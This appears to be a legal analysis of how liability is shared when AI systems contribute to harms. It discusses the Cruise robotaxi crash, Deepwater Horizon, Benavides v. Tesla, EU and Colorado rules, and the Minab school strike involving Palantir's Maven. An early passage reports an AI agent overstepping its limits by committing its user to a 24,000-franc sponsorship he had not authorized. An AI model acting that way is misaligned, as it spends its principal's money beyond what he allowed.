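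If three AI developers agreed to skip an expensive safety test, a court could find a common design. If each skipped it without consulting the others, they acted independently, even if the consequences were the same. A developer and a terrorist who misuses its model have no common design either. The developer might still be liable for substantially assisting the attack through carelessness, but only if it owed the victims a duty.

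An AI system can't be a partner in a wrong, because it is not a legal person. Courts still have to divide responsibility between its user and its developer, and Yao proposes that they use the interaction log to find where the system departed from what the user had authorized. In one case from March 2026, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By morning it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorized the approach to the organizers but not the payment. Under a California law, AB 316, the developer could not escape liability just by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

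### Divisible and indivisible injury

Most contributors to a compound catastrophe act independently. Each contributor's liability depends first on whether the injury is divisible, meaning the evidence shows which wrongdoer caused which part.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. It stopped, but because its software had misidentified the type of collision, it then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

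Suppose the first car broke her leg and the dragging tore her skin. Cruise would not have to pay for the broken leg, because it did not cause it. The human driver, however, is a but-for cause of both injuries, because the robotaxi would not have dragged her if the first car had not thrown her into its path. Unless the dragging counts as a superseding cause, the driver is liable for everything and Cruise only for what its own failures added, so dividing the injury helps only the later wrongdoer.

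The robotaxi's own impact falls between the two. If no careful driver or well-designed system could have stopped in time, Cruise was at fault only for what happened after the robotaxi hit her. Cruise settled with her, so no court had to decide any of this.

If she had died of blood loss from all her wounds together, the injury would have been indivisible, since nobody can assign part of a death to one vehicle. Under the Second Restatement, a defendant that wants to pay for only part of a harm has to prove that the harm can be divided, so poor evidence can leave it liable for the whole harm.

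In the pandemic case, as in the Cruise crash, one party helped cause all of the harm and the other only part of it. The developer's carelessness was a cause of all 50,000 deaths, but the health authority's delay was a cause of only 48,000, so the authority could not be liable for the other 2,000.

In the heatwave case, the 300 deaths are divisible in principle. The developer alone would be liable for the 40 people killed by the heat and the AI failure, and the operator alone for the 80 killed by the heat and the operator's error. Both would be liable for the 160 people, more than half the total, who died only because everything went wrong, since each of those deaths is indivisible.

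In practice, nobody could tell which families belong to which group. A correct decision by the operator would have had a four in five chance of saving any given victim, even higher than the chance that a correct forecast would have saved them. A court willing to rely on those figures would hold both parties liable for every death.

### Who pays an insolvent party's share

For an indivisible injury, the traditional rule in England and America is joint and several liability. A court can order any liable wrongdoer to pay the victims' whole recoverable loss, though the victims can't collect it twice. The victims can therefore sue whichever wrongdoer has money, and that wrongdoer has to bring a contribution claim against the others to recover what it paid beyond its share.

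Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share, and the victims have to collect from each of them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common American compromise in which defendants whose fault reaches a threshold, often 50 or 51 per cent, are jointly and severally liable, while those below it pay only their own shares.

Some places also reallocate the share of a party that cannot pay, usually by dividing it among the others in proportion to their fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the solvent defendants were 10 and 40 per cent at fault, and reallocation raised their shares to 20 and 80 per cent.

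Suppose a catastrophe causes a $1 billion loss. The developer is 10 per cent at fault, the operator 60 per cent and a contractor 30 per cent. The victims are not at fault, and the contractor is insolvent and pays nothing. The table shows the final position, in millions of dollars, after all contribution claims.

| Rule | Developer pays | Operator pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, victims collect from developer | 400 | 600 | 0 |
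| Joint and several, victims collect from operator | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Joint and several, with reallocation | 143 | 857 | 0 |
| Several | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| Hybrid with a 51 per cent threshold | 100 | 900 | 0 |

If the victims collect everything from the developer, it pays $1 billion and recovers $600 million from the operator. Its claim against the contractor for the other $300 million is worthless. Without reallocation, that loss stays with whichever company the victims collected from. Reallocation splits it between the developer and the operator in proportion to their 10 and 60 per cent shares, so the developer pays an extra $43 million and the operator an extra $257 million.

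If the operator is insolvent too, the developer pays the full $1 billion under joint and several liability, with or without reallocation. Under several liability or the hybrid, the developer still pays $100 million, and the victims do not recover the remaining $900 million.

The hybrid also makes small differences in fault very expensive. If the operator were 50 per cent at fault and the contractor 40, the operator would pay $500 million and the victims would lose $400 million. Moving one percentage point of fault from the contractor to the operator would raise the operator's bill to $900 million. In a catastrophe with many contributors, perhaps nobody would reach the threshold, and the hybrid would work the same way as several liability.

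A party can reach the threshold for joint and several liability because a court adds another party's share of fault to its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 45 per cent of the fault on an employer and 19 per cent on its employee. The court added the two shares because an employer answers for its employees, and the total, 64 per cent, passed the state's 60 per cent threshold. Courts would not normally combine the shares of a developer and a separate company that deploys its model.

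### Deepwater Horizon

The percentages in these examples are invented. In a real case, a judge or jury has to choose them, and the Deepwater Horizon litigation shows the factors they consider.

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico caused an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. In September 2014, Judge Carl Barbier assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP grossly negligent in 2010 oil spill, judge says* quotes his finding that BP was reckless and the other two were negligent.

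The ruling, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014), focuses on a single test. Before the crew replaced the heavy drilling mud in the well with seawater, they had to check that the cement was holding back the oil and gas. The pressure readings conflicted, so the test had failed, but BP's supervisor on the rig declared it a success. About an hour later, a BP engineer in Houston told him, in effect, that the readings did not support this. They had roughly 36 minutes left to stop the work, but neither man ordered a new test, and the supervisor told the crew to carry on. Judge Barbier considered a second test an extremely light burden compared with the harm it could have prevented.

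Barbier also listed eight negligent acts by BP that contributed to the disaster, and found that three of them were driven by profit. BP had also pumped cement that had not passed a stability test. This did not cause the blowout, but Barbier counted it as further evidence of recklessness.

Under the Third Restatement, judges and juries should base fault percentages on both how bad each party's conduct was and how strongly it was connected to the harm, so the percentages don't measure how much each party caused. The Restatement gives no formula for combining the two factors, so a different judge could have heard the same evidence and arrived at 60 or 75 per cent.

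The percentages also did not determine who finally paid, because BP had promised in its contracts with Transocean and Halliburton to cover compensation that those firms owed for pollution from the well. Barbier had ruled in 2012 that these promises bound BP. Separately, the finding of gross negligence raised the maximum federal penalty. Press reports put BP's extra exposure at up to $18 billion.

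### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

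McGee admitted he had been distracted, and he settled separately. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement. At trial, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been overriding the car's own controls by pressing the accelerator.

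In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. Florida generally applies several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share.

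But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, nearly twice the whole loss, for an accident in which it was 33 per cent at fault. A company that considers only its likely share of compensation can badly underestimate what it may have to pay.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups supported the appeal in July with the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the missing features were not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars brake for hazards that aren't there. These arguments dispute that the car was defective, and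 if the appeals court accepts them, Tesla will owe nothing.

In another supporting brief, described in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. This objection is weak because a company can behave outrageously even if somebody else was more at fault. The foundation also contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would be a good reason to reverse the award if the judges agree.

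The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation and $387 million if based on the whole loss. The second figure is more than the jury awarded, so the cap would help Tesla only if the court used the company's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

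### New rules in Europe and Colorado

The European Union imposes joint and several liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

Under the EU directive (Council of the European Union, 2024), an injured person can recover the whole loss from any company liable for it. A developer whose defective model is a component of someone else's product is liable alongside that product's manufacturer. Whoever pays can then seek recourse from the others under national law. A manufacturer can agree to waive this right against a small software firm, but the waiver doesn't change what the firm owes victims.

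A company's liability also stays the same when a third party's act helped cause the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness in a product. In the heatwave case, the grid operator's error would not reduce what the developer of a defective forecasting system owed to the families. In the pandemic case, if a court held that a model without proper safeguards was defective, the attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability either. The directive is firmer on intervening acts than negligence law is.

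The victims would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the directive requires them to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost data and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. A factory that lost a week's production in the blackout would get nothing under the directive. If the liable companies are insolvent, a member state can choose to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without using public money.

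Colorado has adopted a different rule for a much narrower set of cases. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), courts must allocate fault between an AI system's developer and its deployer according to their relative fault. The provision creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

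The law also voids contract terms that would make one of the two companies cover liability arising from the other's conduct. It would therefore void promises like those BP made to its contractors, although both companies could still buy insurance.

All of this applies only to lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law over decisions about people's access to things like jobs, housing, loans and health care, so it would not cover the heatwave or the pandemic. If a legislature extended the same approach to catastrophes and ruled out joint liability, the victims would bear the share of any deployer that went bankrupt.

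### What jurors do with the AI's share of the blame

Jurors who have to set percentages of fault may want to assign some to the AI. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault with and without that option. Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four stories in which a generative AI system was involved in an accidental harm, such as the deletion of a business's files. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. They then learned that the law can't hold an AI system at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

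Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They produced most of the 97 answers that blamed the AI. If the deployer is responsible for its system as an employer is for an employee, it should bear the AI's whole share. In 71 of the 97 answers (73 per cent), at least some of that share went to the user (31 answers), the victim (23) or both (17).

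Part of this is arithmetic. Once the AI is excluded, the other shares have to rise to reach 100 per cent, so a participant who scales them all up in proportion will give the victim and the user a little more. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame for the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). One participant began with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. With the AI excluded, the same person raised the victim's share to 25 and the user's to 45, but lowered the deployer's to 30.

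Most American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so on a $1 billion loss, shifting 15 percentage points of the blame to the victims would cost them $150 million. Joint and several liability would not restore that money, because it covers only what the victims are entitled to recover. It does help when the blame shifts to a user who can't pay.

In the last stage, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and a calculator displayed the results as they typed. Some worked under rules with a threshold, such as the 51 per cent hybrid or a rule that gives nothing to a victim who is half at fault. These participants could have helped the victim by moving a percentage across the threshold, but few did. They crossed a threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. No single rule had a statistically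 significant effect. For the four rules combined, the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

The few participants who moved a share across the rule's threshold rarely gave the money as their reason. One raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 per cent, citing a new assumption about what the company had told its user. Another lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. A judge could not tell from these explanations that the rule had influenced the verdict.

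The experiment is fairly good evidence that people don't invent fault in an innocent company just to get a victim paid. It is weaker evidence about jurors who are near a threshold, since for the 51 per cent hybrid the results are compatible with an effect of almost 15 percentage points. The participants also decided alone, about modest losses, without hearing from lawyers or grieving families. In a study of real verdicts that Nguyen and colleagues cite, juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the fault in states where that would bar any compensation, though other differences between the states may explain the result.

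### Which rule is fairest

Critics of joint and several liability object that it makes the richest defendant pay for other people's faults. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim suffers a $100,000 loss. The victim and a rich defendant are each 1 per cent at fault, and a second defendant is 98 per cent at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. Critics also fear that lawyers will look for some small failing in whichever company has the most money, and that juries will agree with them.

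The main reply is that a party with 1 per cent of the fault can still be a cause of all the harm. In the heatwave case, the 160 people whose deaths required all three causes would have survived if the forecast had been right. The developer is therefore a cause of all 160 deaths, even if a jury thinks the operator behaved far worse. Somebody has to bear an insolvent party's share, and it seems fairer to place it on a company whose carelessness helped to kill people than on the families. Research that Nguyen and colleagues cite did not support the idea that jurors make corporations pay simply because they are rich, though jurors did hold corporations to a higher standard than individuals.

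This reply works less well when the harm would have happened without the defendant. The factory that released 5 tonnes into the river made no difference to whether the fish died. If it counts as a cause, joint and several liability could make it pay for all the damage to the river. Several liability is fairer in such cases, and so is a rule that excludes trivial contributions.

Under several liability, each party pays only for its own fault, which also makes its liability easier to predict and insure. But victims bear the loss when a party cannot pay. In the British asbestos case *Barker v Corus*, the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, so victims some of whose employers had gone out of business stood to lose much of their compensation. Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma within three months.

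Several liability also encourages defendants to blame someone who isn't in court. In the pandemic case, a jury might well put 90 per cent of the fault on the attacker, because he meant to kill. The developer would then owe only a tenth of the loss, even though its safeguards were meant to prevent such an attack, and the attacker could not pay the rest. Under the Third Restatement, however, a party that negligently fails to protect someone from a deliberate wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

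Hybrids protect minor contributors without always leaving victims undercompensated, but they depend on finding one party with most of the fault. Nevada and Oregon instead generally use several liability and keep joint and several liability for certain harms, including pollution by hazardous substances. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar exception for indivisible harms caused by people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI, and expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract. That could work well between two solvent companies, but a bankrupt deployer's promise would be worth nothing to the developer.

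Reallocation addresses part of the deep-pocket objection without making the victims pay. In the $1 billion example, it cuts the developer's worst outcome from $400 million to $143 million as long as the operator can pay. If the developer is the only solvent party, reallocation doesn't help it because no one else can share the loss.

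## When the other contributor is a state at war

A state at war usually has the money to compensate the people it harms, but courts can rarely make it pay, and its legal protection may extend to its suppliers. The US strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab raises both problems, because the officers running the air campaign used an AI-assisted targeting system built by a private company.

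### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School twice. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) recounts a UN fact-finding mission's reconstruction of the attack. The first missile struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had since moved. Missiles also hit the naval base next door, but the mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and not collateral damage.

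Nobody has produced a final count of the dead. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives the figures from the UN mission and Minab's prosecutor. News reports give two versions of Iranian state media's figure. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, reports 168 dead in total, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports 168 children and 14 teachers dead. The second version probably mistakes the total for the number of children. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives an early American figure.

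| Count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, according to Gulf News | 168 | most |
| Iranian state media, according to The New Arab | 182 | 168 |
| OPB, March 2026 | at least 165 | not given |

The US military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier and did not update the listing when its use changed. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relays American reporting that an intelligence analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

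The UN mission also found that the US had acted on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The two accounts could both be true, since the old listing would explain why planners thought the building was military, and the intelligence about the commander would explain why they attacked it that morning.

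The targeting system was Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes it as a single program in which officers can plan a strike in minutes, when planning once took hours or days. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, can suggest and rank targets, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarize documents. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

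People were supposed to check each target. Former officers and others who knew about the campaign told Albergotti that the compound was probably on a list that US Central Command had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could examine. Reviewers would normally have looked at the compound again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

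### How the blame moved

Claude was suspected first. Reports had recently linked it to the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and its developer, Anthropic, was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed US officials, that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It added that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

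A week later Albergotti's sources, most of them also unnamed, blamed the people who had compiled the target list. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. In July three unnamed sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab reports that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

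In September, Bloomberg described an unpublished internal Pentagon review that put AI back on the list of causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in the review cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates these findings, because AI is only one of four factors and the criticism is of how people used it. According to American reporting relayed by 凤凰网, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

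According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is an informed opinion, not evidence about this strike. In late November, former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

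The official position has changed less. Central Command's commander said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility or released the inquiry's findings. The UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime. In its view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway, which went beyond negligence. The White House rejected the report.

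Albergotti's sources and the Pentagon review may both be right. Human analysts put the school on the target list and left it there, and the review concerns why nobody removed it before the strike. Applying the but-for test to that failure means asking what would have happened with the same old data but without Maven. If staff would have checked recent images by hand, their reliance on Maven was a cause of the deaths, even though the software may have worked exactly as designed. If they would have approved the target without checking, their reliance was not a cause. The accounts of CNN's sources make the second possibility more likely, because officers who ignored explicit warnings might also have ignored their own doubts.

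The factors could also have made each other worse, because a reduced staff with many targets to review is less likely to catch old data. An article in Lawfare urged investigators to consider whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the offices that protect civilians had helped to make the attack possible. Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Using more AI to correct an overreliance on AI makes more sense if staff had wrongly assumed that the software was already checking the intelligence.

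### Why the families can rarely sue

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state in its own courts without its consent. The United States consented to many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but the Act excludes claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military" in time of war and any claim that arises in a foreign country. Either exception would defeat a suit by the Minab families. They could not avoid these exceptions by suing the officers personally, because federal law substitutes the government as defendant when its employees were doing their jobs.

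A different rule bars courts in other countries from trying a state for what its armed forces do. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had broken this rule by letting victims of Nazi Germany's war crimes sue Germany. An Iranian court might hear the families' case anyway, but they could collect only from American property within the court's reach.

The nearest precedent on suppliers' liability is *Koohi v. United States* (1992). After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis, the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court in California dismissed both claims. It held that "time of war" did not require a declaration of war, and that a military force in combat owes no duty of reasonable care to the people at whom it directs its weapons, even when it has mistaken civilians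 for the enemy. Allowing a suit against the makers would have created such a duty indirectly, so they were protected too, and the court did not need to decide whether Aegis was defective.

Four years earlier, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the Supreme Court had given suppliers a narrower defence. A Marine pilot drowned when his helicopter crashed during training, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The military's contract required it to open outward. The court held that a supplier escapes liability under state law for a dangerous design if it meets three conditions:

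1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defence generally does not cover a stock product or a defect that the specifications did not address. It applies to military equipment in both peace and war, whereas the rule in *Koohi* depends on combat.

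### Hencely v. Fluor

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far the exception for combat protects contractors. The case concerns a 2016 suicide attack at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. The attacker, Ahmad Nayeb, worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services to the base. The military had wanted contractors to hire Afghans, and it approved Nayeb although it knew he had once been involved with the Taliban.

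Base rules required Fluor to escort Nayeb outside his work area. Instead, he went undetected for nearly an hour after his shift, carrying a bomb he had built on the base with tools he had checked out at work. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, Nayeb blew himself up. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, leaving Hencely permanently disabled. The Army investigated and found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised Nayeb poorly.

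Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the claim, reasoning that federal law barred any such suit against a contractor that was part of combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the exception for combatant activities protects the government and does not itself apply to contractors. *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what the victim is suing over. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas compared the contract to an order for an air conditioner that specifies only the cooling capacity, which the maker can meet while still including the safety features that state law requires. The ruling allowed Hencely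 to continue his case but did not decide whether Fluor was liable.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued in dissent that the Constitution gives the federal government exclusive power over war, which excludes state negligence law. Fluor intended to blame the military at trial. Lawyers might therefore cross-examine commanders and demand sensitive documents, and a jury might then have to decide whether those commanders had been foolish to let a former Taliban member onto the base. Alito also feared that contractors in a war zone would start weighing their orders against what a jury might think years later.

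The dissent also raises a problem of shared liability. If Fluor and the military were both at fault, South Carolina law could make Fluor pay all the compensation, because the military is immune. Other defendants cannot recover an immune state's share, just as they could not if it were bankrupt.

Alito's objection would be even stronger in a suit over Minab, where a jury could hardly judge the software without asking who chose the target and on what intelligence. The majority replies that Congress can bar such suits. Congress has expressly protected contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme, for example, but has passed no similar law for contractors in combat zones.

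### What the rulings mean for suppliers of targeting systems

How these rulings affect an AI company depends on what the company did. Suppose a military strikes a school because its targeting system presented a ten-year-old record as current.

In one version, the military had ordered this design, with specifications that required the supplier to show every site on the existing list without a warning about old records. The supplier complied, and told the military that some entries might be out of date. The supplier meets all three of *Boyle*'s conditions, and *Hencely* leaves that defence intact.

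The supplier's position is weaker if the military bought a standard product or never specified how the system should handle old records. The product would then resemble the air conditioner. This matters for AI because companies often adapt commercial products for military use. Maven, for example, runs on Gotham, a Palantir platform that police forces and private companies have also used. A supplier that shows nobody asked it to check the data has not shown that the government approved a design without a check. The families would still have to prove that a careful supplier would have included one.

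Now suppose the contract required the system to block any target until an analyst had reviewed images less than 90 days old, and the supplier switched off the block to make the system faster. *Hencely* fits this version best, because the supplier broke the military's instructions and its carelessness was therefore not a military decision.

In the last version, the supplier's engineers know that the software strips the dates from imported records, and they keep quiet to protect the contract. The supplier fails *Boyle*'s third condition, which is meant to stop companies from gaining by silence. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about. A company that never tested how its software handles old records has nothing to disclose, so it may keep a defence that it would have lost by finding the danger and hiding it. The military can reduce this incentive not to test by requiring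 tests in the contract, since a supplier that skipped them would break its instructions.

Suppliers without a *Boyle* defence could still rely on *Koohi*. Neither opinion in *Hencely* mentions *Koohi*, whose reasoning now looks doubtful where the supplier's own wrongdoing is at issue, because it protected the makers of Aegis regardless of what the Navy had ordered. But *Koohi* addressed people at whom the US military had aimed its own weapons, as the Minab victims were, whereas Hencely was an American soldier injured by an enemy bomber. Until a court reconsiders *Koohi*, suppliers of targeting systems have a good argument that they owe such victims no duty of care.

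The families would also need evidence now in an unpublished Pentagon review. The supplier could argue that it isn't liable because the officer's approval of the strike was an intervening act.

### The exclusion in SB 53

California's SB 53 does little to fill this gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so the law does not require a developer to plan for deaths its model might contribute to in a lawful U.S. military operation.

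The exclusion covers only "lawful" operations, so it would not cover the Minab strike if the UN mission is right that the strike was a war crime. But developers write their safety frameworks in advance, when they can hardly predict which operations will turn out to be unlawful. Even without the exclusion, the strike probably falls outside the main definition, which covers serious crimes only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, because a human apparently approved the target. The families' best reply would be that approval is hardly meaningful oversight when forces are striking a target every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have examined the Minab site well before the campaign began.

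### When several states share responsibility

International law holds states responsible to each other. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules in 2001, and courts treat many of them as binding custom. A state that commits a wrongful act must make full reparation. If several states are responsible for the same act, the injured state can hold each of them responsible, but it cannot recover more than its loss. A state that pays can seek contributions from the others.

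A state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible for its assistance if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful had the assisting state committed it. Fighting on the same side does not make a state responsible for everything its ally does. An ally that passed on the coordinates of a building it knew to be a school could be responsible, but one that passed them on in good faith would not be responsible on this ground.

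The rules are less clear when states commit separate wrongs that combine into one harm, as in many compound catastrophes. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its part in a war that involved several armies and militias. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The judges accepted that one contributor may sometimes have to repair all of an injury that several caused. They said that in other situations responsibility should be divided, but gave no formula for dividing it.

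These rules do not bind private suppliers, and a state can use the court only against another state that has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over the airliner. In a 1996 settlement the US agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, or about $249,000 for each victim. A friendship treaty that gave Iran a basis for later cases ended in 2019. The UN mission has called for full compensation over Minab, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), but the mission's report is not binding.

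### Should commanders answer alone?

There is a good case for holding commanders, and the states they serve, solely responsible. They decide whether to attack, and the law of war obliges them to take all feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued soon after the strike that the reported use of outdated intelligence was a failure of this duty. Suppliers often cannot see how a military uses their software or what secret intelligence it relies on. An officer who can blame the software may also check targets less carefully. Claude drew early attention even though the school had been on a human-made list for years, which shows how readily people look to a machine for an explanation.

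But a commander can check only what time and staff allow, and suppliers sell these systems partly on their speed. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets". A supplier also knows things that no officer can discover during a campaign, such as how its product treats a record with no date. If only commanders are responsible, a supplier that withholds this information risks at most losing a contract.

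Like any large customer, the military can punish a bad supplier, and it has strong reasons to do so when faulty equipment endangers its own troops. Its reasons are weaker when the victims are foreign civilians, because the state is immune and doesn't have to pay them damages, so it has none to recover from the company that made the mistake more likely.

Blaming the supplier also doesn't require blaming the commander less, because blame for a death, unlike compensation, is not a fixed quantity. An officer who approves a strike without checking the target is fully responsible for that decision, whether or not a company also hid a defect. The better rule is therefore to keep commanders responsible for every strike and to make suppliers liable as well when they break their instructions or conceal what they know. *Hencely* moves American law towards that rule, but it also gives suppliers a reason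 to negotiate contracts that promise less. A military that wants its suppliers to be careful will have to specify in the contract the checks it expects, including the one that some of Central Command's staff assumed Maven was already making.

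## What accident investigators mean by a cause

Accident investigators look for causes that somebody can change before the next accident, while courts use causes to decide who should pay or be punished. The two may therefore describe the same event very differently.

Air accident investigators take their basic rules from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Under the annex, the only purpose of an investigation is prevention, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, works the same way. Federal law also bars both sides in a suit for damages over an accident from using any part of the Board's report on it, according to the closing page of the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

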